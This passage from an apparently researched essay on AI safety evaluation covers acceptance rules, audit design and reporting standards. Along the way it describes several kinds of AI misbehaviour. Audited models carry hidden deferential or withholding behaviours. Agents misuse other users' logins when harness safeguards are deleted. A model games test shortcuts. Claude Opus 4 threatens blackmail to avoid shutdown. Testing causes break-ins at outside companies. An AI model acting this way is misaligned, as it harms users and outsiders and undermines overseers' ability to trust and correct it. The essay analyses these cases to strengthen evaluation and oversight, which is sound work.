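The data may therefore support the claim that inconsistency didn't rise by more than 5 points, but not that it didn't rise at all. The pilot would need about 4,600 bids to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than 1 point, assuming the true rates were equal and the inconsistent bids didn't overlap.

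Lee and colleagues also claim much more than their figures support. They conclude that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. They say the trial measured fairness and the quality of justifications, but they give figures only for inconsistency. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and an AI that consistently marked down small suppliers in the same way as its human partner would score well on this measure.

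The case study mainly illustrates their template, so these gaps matter less for the pilot than for people who copy the method. Another of their templates, for systems that change over time, accepts an update if there is "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. A developer could meet that condition by running a very small test. Replacing the condition with a non-inferiority margin would remove the incentive to test less.

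### Replacing the standard test or adding to it

An auditor with enough budget for two runs doesn't have to choose one test. The fair comparison is between one run of each test and two runs of the standard test. If the runs are independent and the auditor counts a fault as found when either run detects it, the chance of detection is one minus the chance that both runs miss:

| Number of models | Two standard runs | One run of each | Effect |
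|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 91% | +72 points |
| 25 | 84% | 80% | −4 points |
| 70 | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| All 100 | 66.75% | 69.35% | +2.6 points |

Two runs of the targeted test would find 68.5% of the faults, so one run of each is better than two runs of either. With s as the standard test's chance of detection and t as the targeted test's, the effect of replacing the second standard run is:

effect = (1 − s) × (t − s)

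The difference between the tests matters only when the first standard run misses the fault. The first run misses 90% of the time on the five models with large gains and 40% of the time on the 25 with losses, so nearly all of the gain remains while the loss shrinks from 10 points to 4. Adding a targeted test works best when the standard test usually finds the faults that the targeted test is worse at finding.

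Using one run of each on every model passes four of the five rules. The mean is positive, and it is still +1.6 when losses count double. No case loses more than 4 points, and the hardened models lose 0.7 points on average. The policy fails the cap because 25% of models still lose points, but it would pass if only losses of at least 5 points counted.

The AuditBench results allow a similar calculation with real data. For the two behaviours whose detection rates with Petri Sheshadri and colleagues single out, the pooled rates give:

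| Hidden behaviour | Standard audit | Audit with Petri | Two standard audits | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 27% | 64% | 46% | 74% |
| Withholding information out of concern for animals | 94% | 58% | 99.6% | 97% |

Replacing the standard audit with Petri loses 36 points on the animal-welfare models. Replacing only the second of two standard audits loses about 2 points there and still gains 28 on the deferential models.

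These figures assume that the audits are independent and that the four models with each behaviour are equally easy to audit. If the models differ, the pooled rates are misleading, because a second audit helps less on a model that the first is almost certain to miss. If each model's observed rate equals its true rate, the published totals limit the size of this error. The gain on the deferential models is then at least 23 points, and the result for the animal-welfare models is between a loss of about 5 points and a gain of nearly 2, whichever way the detections are split among the four models in each group.

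All the Petri audits of one model also used the same saved summaries, so another set of conversations might have given different results. Running one Petri audit and one standard audit takes more computing than running two standard audits. On the other twelve behaviours, where Petri lowered detection on average, using both kinds could still do slightly worse than repeating the standard audit.

Mixing separate audits has one advantage over adding Petri to a single audit. An auditor who hasn't read the summaries still asks the ordinary questions that reading them tends to displace.

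When tests can raise false alarms, the auditor must also decide how to combine their results. *Head-to-head comparison of diagnostic accuracy of TB screening tests* compares two approaches in 1,392 adults with persistent coughs. In the first, patients take the second test only if the first is negative, and a positive result on either test makes the overall result positive. In the second, patients take the second test only if the first is positive, and the overall result is positive only if both tests are.

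Suppose a developer combines the two tests from the release example, which catch 80% and 30% of faults and each raise false alarms on 1% of sound models. If the tests are independent, acting on either alarm catches 86% of faults with about 2% false alarms, and is worth 16.1 units per model. Requiring both alarms nearly eliminates false alarms but catches only 24% of faults, and is worth 4.7 units. The targeted test alone is worth 15.2 units, so adding the standard test and acting on either alarm gains only 0.9. The standard test is worth 5.5 units by itself, but the targeted test already catches most of the faults it would find. If the standard test costs more than 0.9 units per model to run, the developer shouldn't add it.

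Testing in sequence also takes fewer runs. In the running example, an auditor who runs the targeted test only when the standard test finds nothing would need about 157 runs instead of 200 to find the same number of faults. This works only because each model in the example has one fault. A real system may have several, so finding one is not a reason to stop looking for others.

### Expected value, caps and absolute refusals

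The main argument for maximising expected value is that, over many decisions, it finds the most faults, weighted by severity. It also has some appeal on grounds of fairness, because someone who depended on one of the 100 models, without knowing which, would prefer the targeted test for its higher average chance of detection. Rejecting the test would also harm people, because the faults in five models would then almost certainly go unnoticed.

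The appeal to fairness fails when people know which group they are in. Users of hardened models have no reason to accept a lower chance of detection if the auditor could keep the standard test for them. Maximising expected value also requires the numbers that are hardest to obtain, such as how often rare gains occur and how severe each fault is.

Capping the share of people made worse off avoids some of that guesswork because it doesn't require deciding how much gain makes up for a given loss. The number of people who lose also matters for practical reasons. *What's the Harm?* notes that harm to individual users can affect their behaviour and the company's reputation and operations. But where the data give only a range for the share made worse off, the auditor has to show that the top of the range is below the cap.

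Whether changes pass a cap also depends on how the developer groups them. Two changes that each harm a different 8% of users pass a 10% cap separately but fail it together. Under the positive-mean rule, a developer can instead get a harmful change accepted by bundling it with a beneficial one. The auditor can reduce both problems by evaluating each change separately and comparing the final system with the original.

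Refusing some losses outright makes most sense when a gain elsewhere can't make up for them, as with break-ins at companies that never agreed to take part in a test. A fixed limit that applies regardless of benefits also protects against motivated reasoning, because someone who wants to run a risky test can usually find an estimate of its benefits that justifies the risk.

A ban on all risk would end the testing of capable agents, so the limit has to be a probability. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) showed that this creates a problem for absolute moral rules, because actions that are each permissible can be impermissible together. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and each test has a risk of 0.9 in 1,000, every test is allowed, but 100 tests together have a 9% chance of causing the loss. Testers can reduce this problem by applying the limit to a whole year's testing, although a year is a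 somewhat arbitrary period.

The three approaches suit different kinds of loss. For harm to outsiders, the auditor should first set a limit on its probability, which no expected gain should override. Among the tests that meet this limit, the auditor can choose the one with the highest severity-weighted mean. Caps and group floors work better as reasons to redesign a test than as rules for accepting or rejecting it. In the running example, the group floor draws attention to the hardened models, for which keeping the standard test is the better policy.

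## How acceptance rules perform in practice

The verdicts on the running example relied on the true effect for every model. In practice, evaluators have only small, noisy samples and often apply a rule to a long series of changes. Liu and Long (2026) tested ten acceptance rules under those conditions in *Masked Erosion* and found that several let an agent's safeguards gradually disappear.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

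A harness is the text that turns a language model into an agent, including its instructions, notes and rules for using tools. Some agents improve by editing their own harness. In the experiment, the old and new versions attempt the same batch of tasks, usually 40, after each edit. An acceptance rule determines which version to keep. This process normally runs for eight rounds. On average, four of the 40 tasks contain a trap that could lead the agent to do harm.

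So and colleagues used two simulated environments, each with four written safeguards:

- In AppWorld, an agent runs errands in apps such as Gmail and Venmo. The trap is a note that holds another user's working login. The safeguards label each note with its owner, tell the agent to use a login only if it matches the requester's own, tell it to check the account after logging in, and warn it never to act on another person's account.
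- In OpsSim, an agent clears out-of-date entries from a computer service. The trap is a note suggesting a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards tell the agent to stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting, avoid administrator rights and rehearse broad deletions first.

The researchers ran 411 loops. In 393 of them, every edit deleted one randomly chosen safeguard, and in the other 18 a language model rewrote the harness freely.

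| Rule | Keep the new harness if |
|---|---|
| Higher score | It completes more tasks in the batch |
| Both halves | It does no worse on either half of the batch and better on at least one |
| Paired test | McNemar's test finds a significant rise in completed tasks |
| Frozen safety text | It has a higher score after the old safety text is restored |
| Mixed | It passes the paired test if the edit weakens a safeguard, or has a higher score otherwise |
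| Partial harm check | It has a higher score and no new harm in a fifth of the batch's trap tasks |
| Full harm check | It has a higher score and no new harm in any of the batch's trap tasks |
| Large harm audit | It has a higher score, no new harm and at most 5% harm in 120 extra runs |
| One-at-a-time audit | It has a higher score and stays safe when any single safeguard is removed |
| Paired test with a harm limit | It passes the paired test, and harm on the batch has probably not risen by more than 10 points |

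### Why a deletion can look harmless

So and colleagues measured how often the agent did harm with every combination of the four safeguards. The table gives some of the AppWorld results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study, and for the weaker Qwen3-30B.

| Safeguards left | Trap tasks with misuse, DeepSeek | Trap tasks with misuse, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels only | 0% | 13% |
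| Matching rule only | 1% | 60% |
| General warning only | 17% | 47% |
| Account check only | 42% | 40% |
| None | 69% | 60% |

With DeepSeek, either the owner labels or the matching rule is enough by itself to keep misuse low. If an edit deletes the labels but leaves the matching rule, misuse stays below 3%. Because the remaining safeguard hides the effect of the deletion, So and colleagues call such a deletion masked.

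They count a harness as protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. The harm a deletion adds can't be greater than the new harness's total harm, so for a masked deletion:

added harm ≤ harm rate of the new harness ≤ 5%

Masked deletions added harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left the harness unprotected. At a rate of 1.6%, a batch with four trap tasks would show at least one case of added harm only about 6% of the time. If the rate is 0.8%, the chance of seeing at least one case in n paired runs is 1 − 0.992ⁿ. An 80% chance requires about 200 pairs, or the trap tasks from 50 batches.

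A masked deletion reduces the harness's depth, which is the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected. The AppWorld harness starts with a depth of 2, because deleting both the labels and the matching rule raises misuse to 5.8%. Deleting just one of them reduces the depth to 1, although the agent behaves almost exactly as before.

### Chance gains and real gains

In AppWorld with DeepSeek, deleting a safeguard had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. The higher-score rule still accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, mostly because the new harness happened to do better on that batch. After eight rounds, it had left five of its six harnesses unprotected, four of them with no safeguards. The paired test accepted 4% of deletions and left none of its six unprotected.

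The higher-score rule didn't even produce a better agent. Its final harnesses completed 35.8% of fresh ordinary tasks, compared with 40.0% for the original.

An approximate formula explains the difference between the two rules. Let g be the true gain in the share of tasks completed, σ the standard deviation of the difference on one task, and n the batch size:

z = g√n / σ

chance of acceptance with the higher-score rule ≈ Φ(z)

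chance of acceptance with the paired test ≈ Φ(z − 1.645)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If a deletion changes nothing, z is 0 and the chances are 50% and 5%. Ties make the higher-score rule's true chance somewhat lower than 50%.

Because the paired test is cautious, it accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, while the higher-score rule accepted it in 96%. The paired test can also err in any round, so the chance of at least one error grows as rounds accumulate. In a simulation, the probability that it had left the AppWorld harness unprotected was 19% by round 64 and 77% by round 200.

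The paired test failed much sooner when safeguards interfered with the work. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps for each task, and asking the owner used one of them. DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards therefore produced a real gain, which the paired test detected. The paired test left 7 of 12 harnesses unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 under the higher-score rule.

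Next, So and colleagues gave the agent four steps, which left the safeguards with almost no downside. They controlled the downside of the ask-the-owner rule by having the owner fail to answer on some tasks. The table gives the number of harnesses that the paired test left unprotected.

| Tasks lost because of the rule | Batches of 20 | Batches of 40 | Batches of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | Not run | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
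| 8.3% | Not run | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Not run |

To pass at the 5% level, the new harness must complete at least five tasks that the old one fails, even if it fails none that the old one completes (1/2⁵ is about 3%, while 1/2⁴ is about 6%). If a safeguard makes 15% of tasks fail, deleting it produces about three such differences in a batch of 20, which is too few to pass, and about six in a batch of 40, which is enough.

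The results for batches of 120 are less precise, because the researchers drew the batches from only 60 ordinary and 60 trap tasks and some tasks appeared more than once. Counting each task once would have changed 4 of the 10 accepted deletions to rejections. The comparison between batches of 20 and 40 doesn't have this problem and is enough to establish the direction of the effect.

The paired test measures only whether the agent completes more tasks, so more data would not make it a good measure of safety. It protected the AppWorld harnesses because their safeguards barely hindered the agent, so a developer shouldn't rely on it where safety rules slow the agent down.

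### What checks for harm preserve

Some of the rules measure harm. The table compares five rules, each tested on six AppWorld loops run with DeepSeek. The last column shows misuse on trap tasks when So and colleagues ran the final harnesses with Qwen3-30B instead.

| Rule | Harnesses left unprotected | Average final depth | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
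| Full harm check | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Large harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| One-at-a-time audit | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The large audit kept every harness safe with DeepSeek but still allowed deletions of safeguards that the weaker model, Qwen3-30B, needed. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner labels, so a harness that kept only the matching rule no longer protected it. In a version of OpsSim where each trap had only one effective safeguard, the same audit rejected every harmful deletion. A large enough audit therefore works when safeguards don't overlap, but it can miss the loss of a safeguard when they do.

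The danger from changing models depends on the new model. Qwen3-30B completed only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so an operator would have little reason to use it there. With the stronger GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the harnesses that had lost depth but were still protected when run with DeepSeek did only about 2.5 points more harm than those the paired test kept.

Two of the rules preserve redundancy more directly. Freezing the ask-the-owner rule in the three-step OpsSim kept all six harnesses protected and lowered task success by about 5 points compared with the higher-score rule. The one-at-a-time audit also protected all six, but lowered task success by 35 points because it kept three slow safeguards. Freezing reduces task success much less if the developer knows which text matters.

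When So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts automatically, three times, each final harness kept the login rules word for word. In two of them, however, GEPA had turned the template for stored notes into an instruction to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the safety rules with these two harnesses, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other. This shows that such failures can happen, but there are too few cases to estimate how often.

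### Failed predictions and planted deletions

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before running the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held. Of the other seven, three had results that went in the predicted direction but fell short of the prediction, two underestimated an effect, and two overestimated how well a harm check would work. For example, they expected the full harm check to protect every harness when safeguards didn't overlap, but it failed to protect 5 of 6.

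None of these failures reverses a main claim, but they are a reason to trust the direction of the results more than their exact size. The researchers also developed their explanation of chance acceptance in AppWorld only after an earlier prediction about real gains had failed there. The batch-size results are stronger evidence because the researchers correctly predicted them before the runs.

The planted deletions are a larger limitation, because most loops proposed deleting a whole safeguard every round, which a real optimiser may rarely do. When a language model wrote the edits, it usually weakened a check rather than deleting a safeguard. Of ten accepted changes to safety text, seven weakened a check, and the ten raised success on fresh tasks by an average of 7.5 points. The pressure to remove checks that lower task success therefore seems real, but the study doesn't show how fast deployed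 agents would lose them.

Some safeguards may also be unnecessary. In a separate customer-service simulation, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes it made, even after the researchers deleted the rule requiring confirmation. Losing a written safeguard matters only if the current model or a later replacement depends on it.

### A filter for lost capability

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used an acceptance rule to limit a different loss, damage to a model's general ability. In this August 2026 study from Anthropic, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to correct ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents tried to raise safety scores, and the rule rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability.

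The filter used three benchmarks: 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any benchmark lay entirely below the original model's interval.

With samples of this size, two intervals usually stop overlapping only when the score falls by about 11 to 13 points. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, but IFEval scores fell for all ten. For five faults, the score fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points, close to the largest fall the filter would allow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

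Waiting for the intervals to separate is a weak test. For scores near 50% on 200 prompts, a direct test of the difference would detect a fall of about 10 points. A paired test could be more sensitive, because both versions answered the same prompts. If answers got worse on 30 prompts and better on 10, the score would fall by 10 points, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.002.

Like Lee and colleagues' template for updates, the filter accepts a change unless the data clearly show a loss, so a small sample makes approval easier. With four times as many questions, it would reject drops of about 6 points. In *Masked Erosion*, larger batches made it easier to accept a deletion, because the paired test required clear evidence of a gain. Setting a fixed margin for the loss would avoid both problems, since more data would make it easier to approve changes within the margin and harder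 to approve those beyond it.

Even a stricter version would miss losses that the three benchmarks don't measure. Chen and colleagues list unmeasured abilities as a limitation. A model could get worse at programming or at answering in other languages and still pass, and the average scores could hide losses for some users. The filter also didn't check whether correcting one fault worsened the other nine. The researchers did check this in a later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, where they also rejected methods that increased over-refusal or the model's awareness of being tested.

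### Acceptance rules in law and company policy

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an acceptance rule set in advance. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. Providers may not move the thresholds after seeing the results, but they choose them and can set them loosely at the start.

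The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. A developer that signs its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and proceed only if it is. It must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessments and safeguards. Unlike a non-inferiority margin, this margin is a buffer below the acceptable limit. The code doesn't give a number for the limit or the margin.

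OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These numbers determine which harms count but don't limit how likely such harm may be. The standard for safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves the decision to judgement.

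OpenAI also defines its capability levels in words. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at the Critical level for hacking if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. People can disagree about what such wording requires. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the level below Critical. Outside experts claimed that the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that it required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The two sides could disagree about whether the rule applied even if they accepted the same test results.

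OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes overlapping layers of protection and a judgement at each stage about whether they are sufficient together. Results from So and colleagues suggest that a review that examines only the combined protections could still pass after one layer had stopped working. Testing with each layer switched off in turn would reveal that loss.

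Anthropic relies more on written argument. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes risk reports and has outsiders review them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on claims including that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Readers can question the evidence, but without a stated probability they can't tell how much worse it would have to get to change the verdict.

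Critics also doubt that a bad verdict would bind Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's argument that the current policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic can still choose to wait. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards.

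All these rules concern AI systems, but one of Anthropic's internal goals concerned a test. The company pays outsiders to find ways around the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an internal method that would find at least as much as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with those of bounty programmes run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October.

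The criterion was whether the internal findings were more substantial "in aggregate", much like the positive-mean rule. An automated system could meet it while missing a kind of attack that outsiders regularly find. The criterion also didn't require equal budgets, so meeting it doesn't show which method finds more for the same money. These limitations would matter mainly if Anthropic replaced the bounties with the automated system.

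| Rule | Numerical margin for acceptable worsening | Limit on harm to subgroups | Rule for adopting a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | No, the provider sets thresholds | No, but the provider must consider children and other vulnerable groups | No, it requires testing but not a comparison of tests |
| EU code of practice | No, the developer sets risk tiers and a safety margin | No | No, but it sets quality standards for evaluations |
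| OpenAI's framework | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's policy | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's red-teaming goal | No, only at least equal findings overall | No | Yes |

Industry guidance is no more specific about limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises evaluators to consider how much risk a system adds beyond existing tools such as web search. This advice helps them choose a baseline but not decide how much added risk is too much.

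No single threshold would suit every system, so lawmakers have some reason to let developers set their own. But outsiders then can't predict the decision, and a developer under commercial pressure interprets its own rule. Requiring each developer to publish its margins before testing would keep that flexibility and make the decision easier to check.

### A medical rule for adopting a test

Medicine has a rule for deciding whether to accept a screening test, a step that most AI frameworks leave out. The UK National Screening Committee advises the British government on which screening tests to offer to people without symptoms. Its criteria require that the benefit to individuals outweigh the harms, including false alarms, false reassurance and treatment for disease that would never have caused trouble. The committee also asks for high-quality randomised trials showing that screening reduces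 death or illness, so finding more disease is not enough.

An independent British panel estimated in 2012 that inviting 10,000 women to breast screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths from breast cancer, but would also lead to 129 diagnoses of cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Accepting the programme on these grounds means judging that preventing one death outweighs about three needless diagnoses. The criteria don't specify how many needless diagnoses are acceptable for each death prevented, so they are no more numerical than the AI frameworks. But they do require the committee to count the harms of the test and of the treatment that follows it.

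The committee can also approve a test for only one group. In a draft recommendation of November 2025, it advised against prostate cancer screening for all men but supported it for men with BRCA gene variants that raise their risk. It didn't support a programme for Black men, who are also at higher risk, because the evidence was too uncertain. In the running example, an auditor who uses a targeted test only on the unhardened models makes the same kind of choice.

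The comparison with AI testing fails partly because a person invited to screening may gain or lose from it and can decline, while an AI test can harm outsiders who have no say, as in the 2026 break-ins. The screening rule gives little guidance on harm to outsiders.

AI safety tests also have to be judged faster than cancer screening. A screening trial can run for a decade or more because the disease changes slowly, but developers replace AI models within months, and a test that works on one model may fail on the next. Auditors therefore can't wait for proof that a test reduces injuries and have to rely on indirect measures, such as how many known faults it detects.

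## What a report should contain

The running example shows that an auditor can make the same test look good or bad by choosing which true results to report. Readers can check the verdict only if they have enough information to apply the acceptance rule, or a different one, themselves.

Batalis (2026, *What Did We Actually Measure?*) recommends reading an AI safety evaluation as scientists read any experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. Those claims are often narrower than the headline. For example, OpenAI's models heeded warnings more often in real use than in Hsu and Arnesen's test, but OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test is therefore some evidence about which model is safer, but not about how often a model fails in real use.

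### Eleven items and the errors they prevent

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The decision at stake | Treating a result as important when it couldn't change what anyone does |
| The unit of counting and how the auditor chose the cases | Reading the failure rate among suspicious cases as the rate in ordinary use |
| The standard test and the budget of each test | Crediting the targeted test with a gain that came from extra computing |
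| The acceptance rule and the date the auditor fixed it | Picking the rule that gives the preferred verdict |
| The mean effect with its interval | Taking a chance difference for an improvement, or a small study's "no difference" for safety |
| The full distribution of effects | Hiding a few large gains and many small losses behind an average |
| Numbers of cases better and worse, beside a rerun control | Missing losses that cancel out, or counting noise as losses |
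| Results for subgroups named in advance | Averaging away a loss that falls on one group |
| The largest losses, each described | Counting a grave failure as one more small loss |
| Harm outside the test, and how the auditor looked for it | Leaving out people who were never among the cases |
| Every tool tried, including failures | Presenting the best of many attempts as the only one |

Auditors should also give the details that any evaluation needs, such as the model's version and settings, the scoring method and their own ties to the developer. If a test can raise false alarms, auditors should report the number of those separately.

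The date of the acceptance rule matters only if readers can verify that date. The auditor can publish the rule before testing starts. If that would reveal too much about the test, the auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the rule's text. When the auditor later releases the rule, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed, because it is practically impossible to write a different text with the same hash.

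A report that leaves out failed tools can show an improvement where there is none. Suppose an auditor tries 12 tools that are all as good as the standard test, and each comparison has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. On average, the best of the 12 will appear to gain about 4 points, more than twice the true gain in the running example. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) reports the results for all 12 of its tools, so readers can allow for this.

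The largest measured loss in a study is usually partly due to chance, so the auditor should rerun that case first. The auditor should then describe the fault, how serious it is and whether anything about the case could have predicted the loss.

Scoring decisions can matter as much as any of these items. In an evaluation of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI cites, METR estimated how long a task the model could complete with a given reliability, measuring length by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and discounting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. A reader who saw only one figure couldn't tell how much it depended on that scoring decision.

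### What current guidance asks for

Governments and developers published several sets of advice on reporting in 2026. *Best Practice* (July 2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests from NIST, the American standards institute, and refers evaluators to that draft for more detail on choosing benchmarks and designing the test procedure. AAIMES members have also written a series of posts. The one most directly about reporting is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian government hosts.

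The table compares these two documents and OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 with the eleven items.

| Item | International Network | AAIMES Network | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision at stake | Purpose of the test | Purpose and context of use | The claim the test supports |
| Choice of cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard test and budget | Partly, a baseline is optional | No | Yes, for comparisons of AI systems |
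| Acceptance rule and date | No, but it endorses registering plans in advance | No | No |
| Mean with interval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full distribution | Partly, it suggests worst-case statistics for risk | No | No |
| Cases better and worse, with rerun control | No, only repeated trials | No | No |
| Named subgroups | No | No | No |
| Largest losses | Partly, evaluators sort failures by type | No | No |
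| Harm outside the test | No | No | No |
| All tools tried | Yes, for settings | No | Partly, choices that shaped the result |

Some of these gaps follow from the documents' purposes. The International Network excludes adversarial testing, the interpretation of results and tests of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment. Both mainly cover what a model can do, whereas many targeted safety tests are meant to detect what it does wrong. They also cover how to evaluate AI systems, not how to compare tests. But an auditor could follow all three documents without reporting that a test had made a quarter of the cases worse.

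In its guidance, OpenAI asks for the most detail on budgets, including tokens, retries, time, cost and, where applicable, the expected cost of each success. But it doesn't ask for confidence intervals, which AAIMES Network wants in almost all evaluations. AAIMES also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to explain to what extent people checked any automatic scoring.

A report that compares two models on the same questions should give the number of cases that got better and the number that got worse. Readers need these counts to see a real difference that overlapping intervals can hide. AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, and warns that a second model with 87 correct answers may not really be better, because the two intervals overlap. That is good advice for this pair, but when both models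 answer the same questions, waiting for the intervals to separate can miss a real difference, as with Chen and colleagues' filter for lost capability.

The International Network has the best advice on failed attempts. It recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. It also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one part of the data and calculating the final results on another, with 20–30% of the questions reserved for this as a starting point. The Network considers skipping this separation one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its advice on registering plans in advance appears only in the glossary, which defines this as agreeing on the experiments and draft reports of results before testing begins.

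Anthropic published its own recommendations in November 2026, noting that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built. Ryan reports that the company wants developers to define what they are measuring before they test, report statistical uncertainty, compare AI graders with human experts and document the set-up so that others can reproduce the result. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that Anthropic separates observational tests of how a model behaves from causal tests of whether an intervention changed that behaviour. A claim about a targeted test's effect is causal, so it needs a comparison to support it.

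In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic also asks researchers seeking grants to measure over-refusal alongside harmful responses. These two totals can't replace a count of flips, because an intervention can leave both unchanged while changing which users get a bad answer.

### How well evaluators report now

The broadest recent audit, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, even though this is the clearest recommendation in official guidance. But many of those benchmarks are unrelated to safety, and a paper that introduces a benchmark has a different purpose from an auditor's report on one model.

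Evidence about safety reports is more anecdotal. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results on dangerous capabilities but usually don't explain why those results, which often look strong, mean that a model is safe. In effect, its criticism is that the reports lack an acceptance rule. The post is one critic's reading of a few companies' documents, not a systematic count.

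AISI criticised scheming evaluations, which place a model in a scenario to see whether it secretly misbehaves, in a July 2025 report. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI said that many of these studies rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses or control conditions, and draw exaggerated conclusions.

The article's main example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Most news coverage didn't explain that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. When the model found a harmless alternative, such as emailing the chief executive, they changed the scenario to remove that option. Researchers who do this work reply that such demonstrations show what a model can do under specific conditions, which is a fair reason to run them. But readers would be much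 less likely to mistake the demonstration for a measure of how often the model resorts to blackmail if they also knew how many versions of the scenario came first and what the model did in each.

### Reporting harms in medical trials

Medicine has the most developed rules for reporting harms alongside benefits. Many medical journals ask authors to follow a checklist called CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. In 2004, John Ioannidis and colleagues added ten recommendations on harms, because trial reports often described benefits in detail and side effects hardly at all. Researchers should define the harms they looked for and explain how they looked. For each group of patients, they should give the number at risk and the absolute frequency of each harm by type and severity. They should also describe the patients who left the trial because of harm.

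Ioannidis and colleagues listed common ways in which reports obscure harm, and most have a counterpart in AI testing:

- Researchers add together side effects of every severity. An auditor does the same by reporting one total for flips.
- They leave out side effects below a chosen frequency, such as 3% of patients. In the running example, a 5% cut-off would retain the rare gains, but a 10% cut-off would remove them.
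- They give an average for a laboratory measurement without the extreme values.
- They call a drug "generally well tolerated" and give no figures.

The recommendation to explain how researchers looked for harm is especially relevant to harm outside the test. Patients report more side effects when researchers ask about specific ones than when they wait for complaints. Similarly, Anthropic's first search of its hacking evaluations missed one of the four break-ins. A count of zero is weak evidence unless readers know what the search covered. A 2023 update to the harms guidance asks researchers to say so when they observe no harmful events, so that readers don't have to guess whether events were left out of the report.

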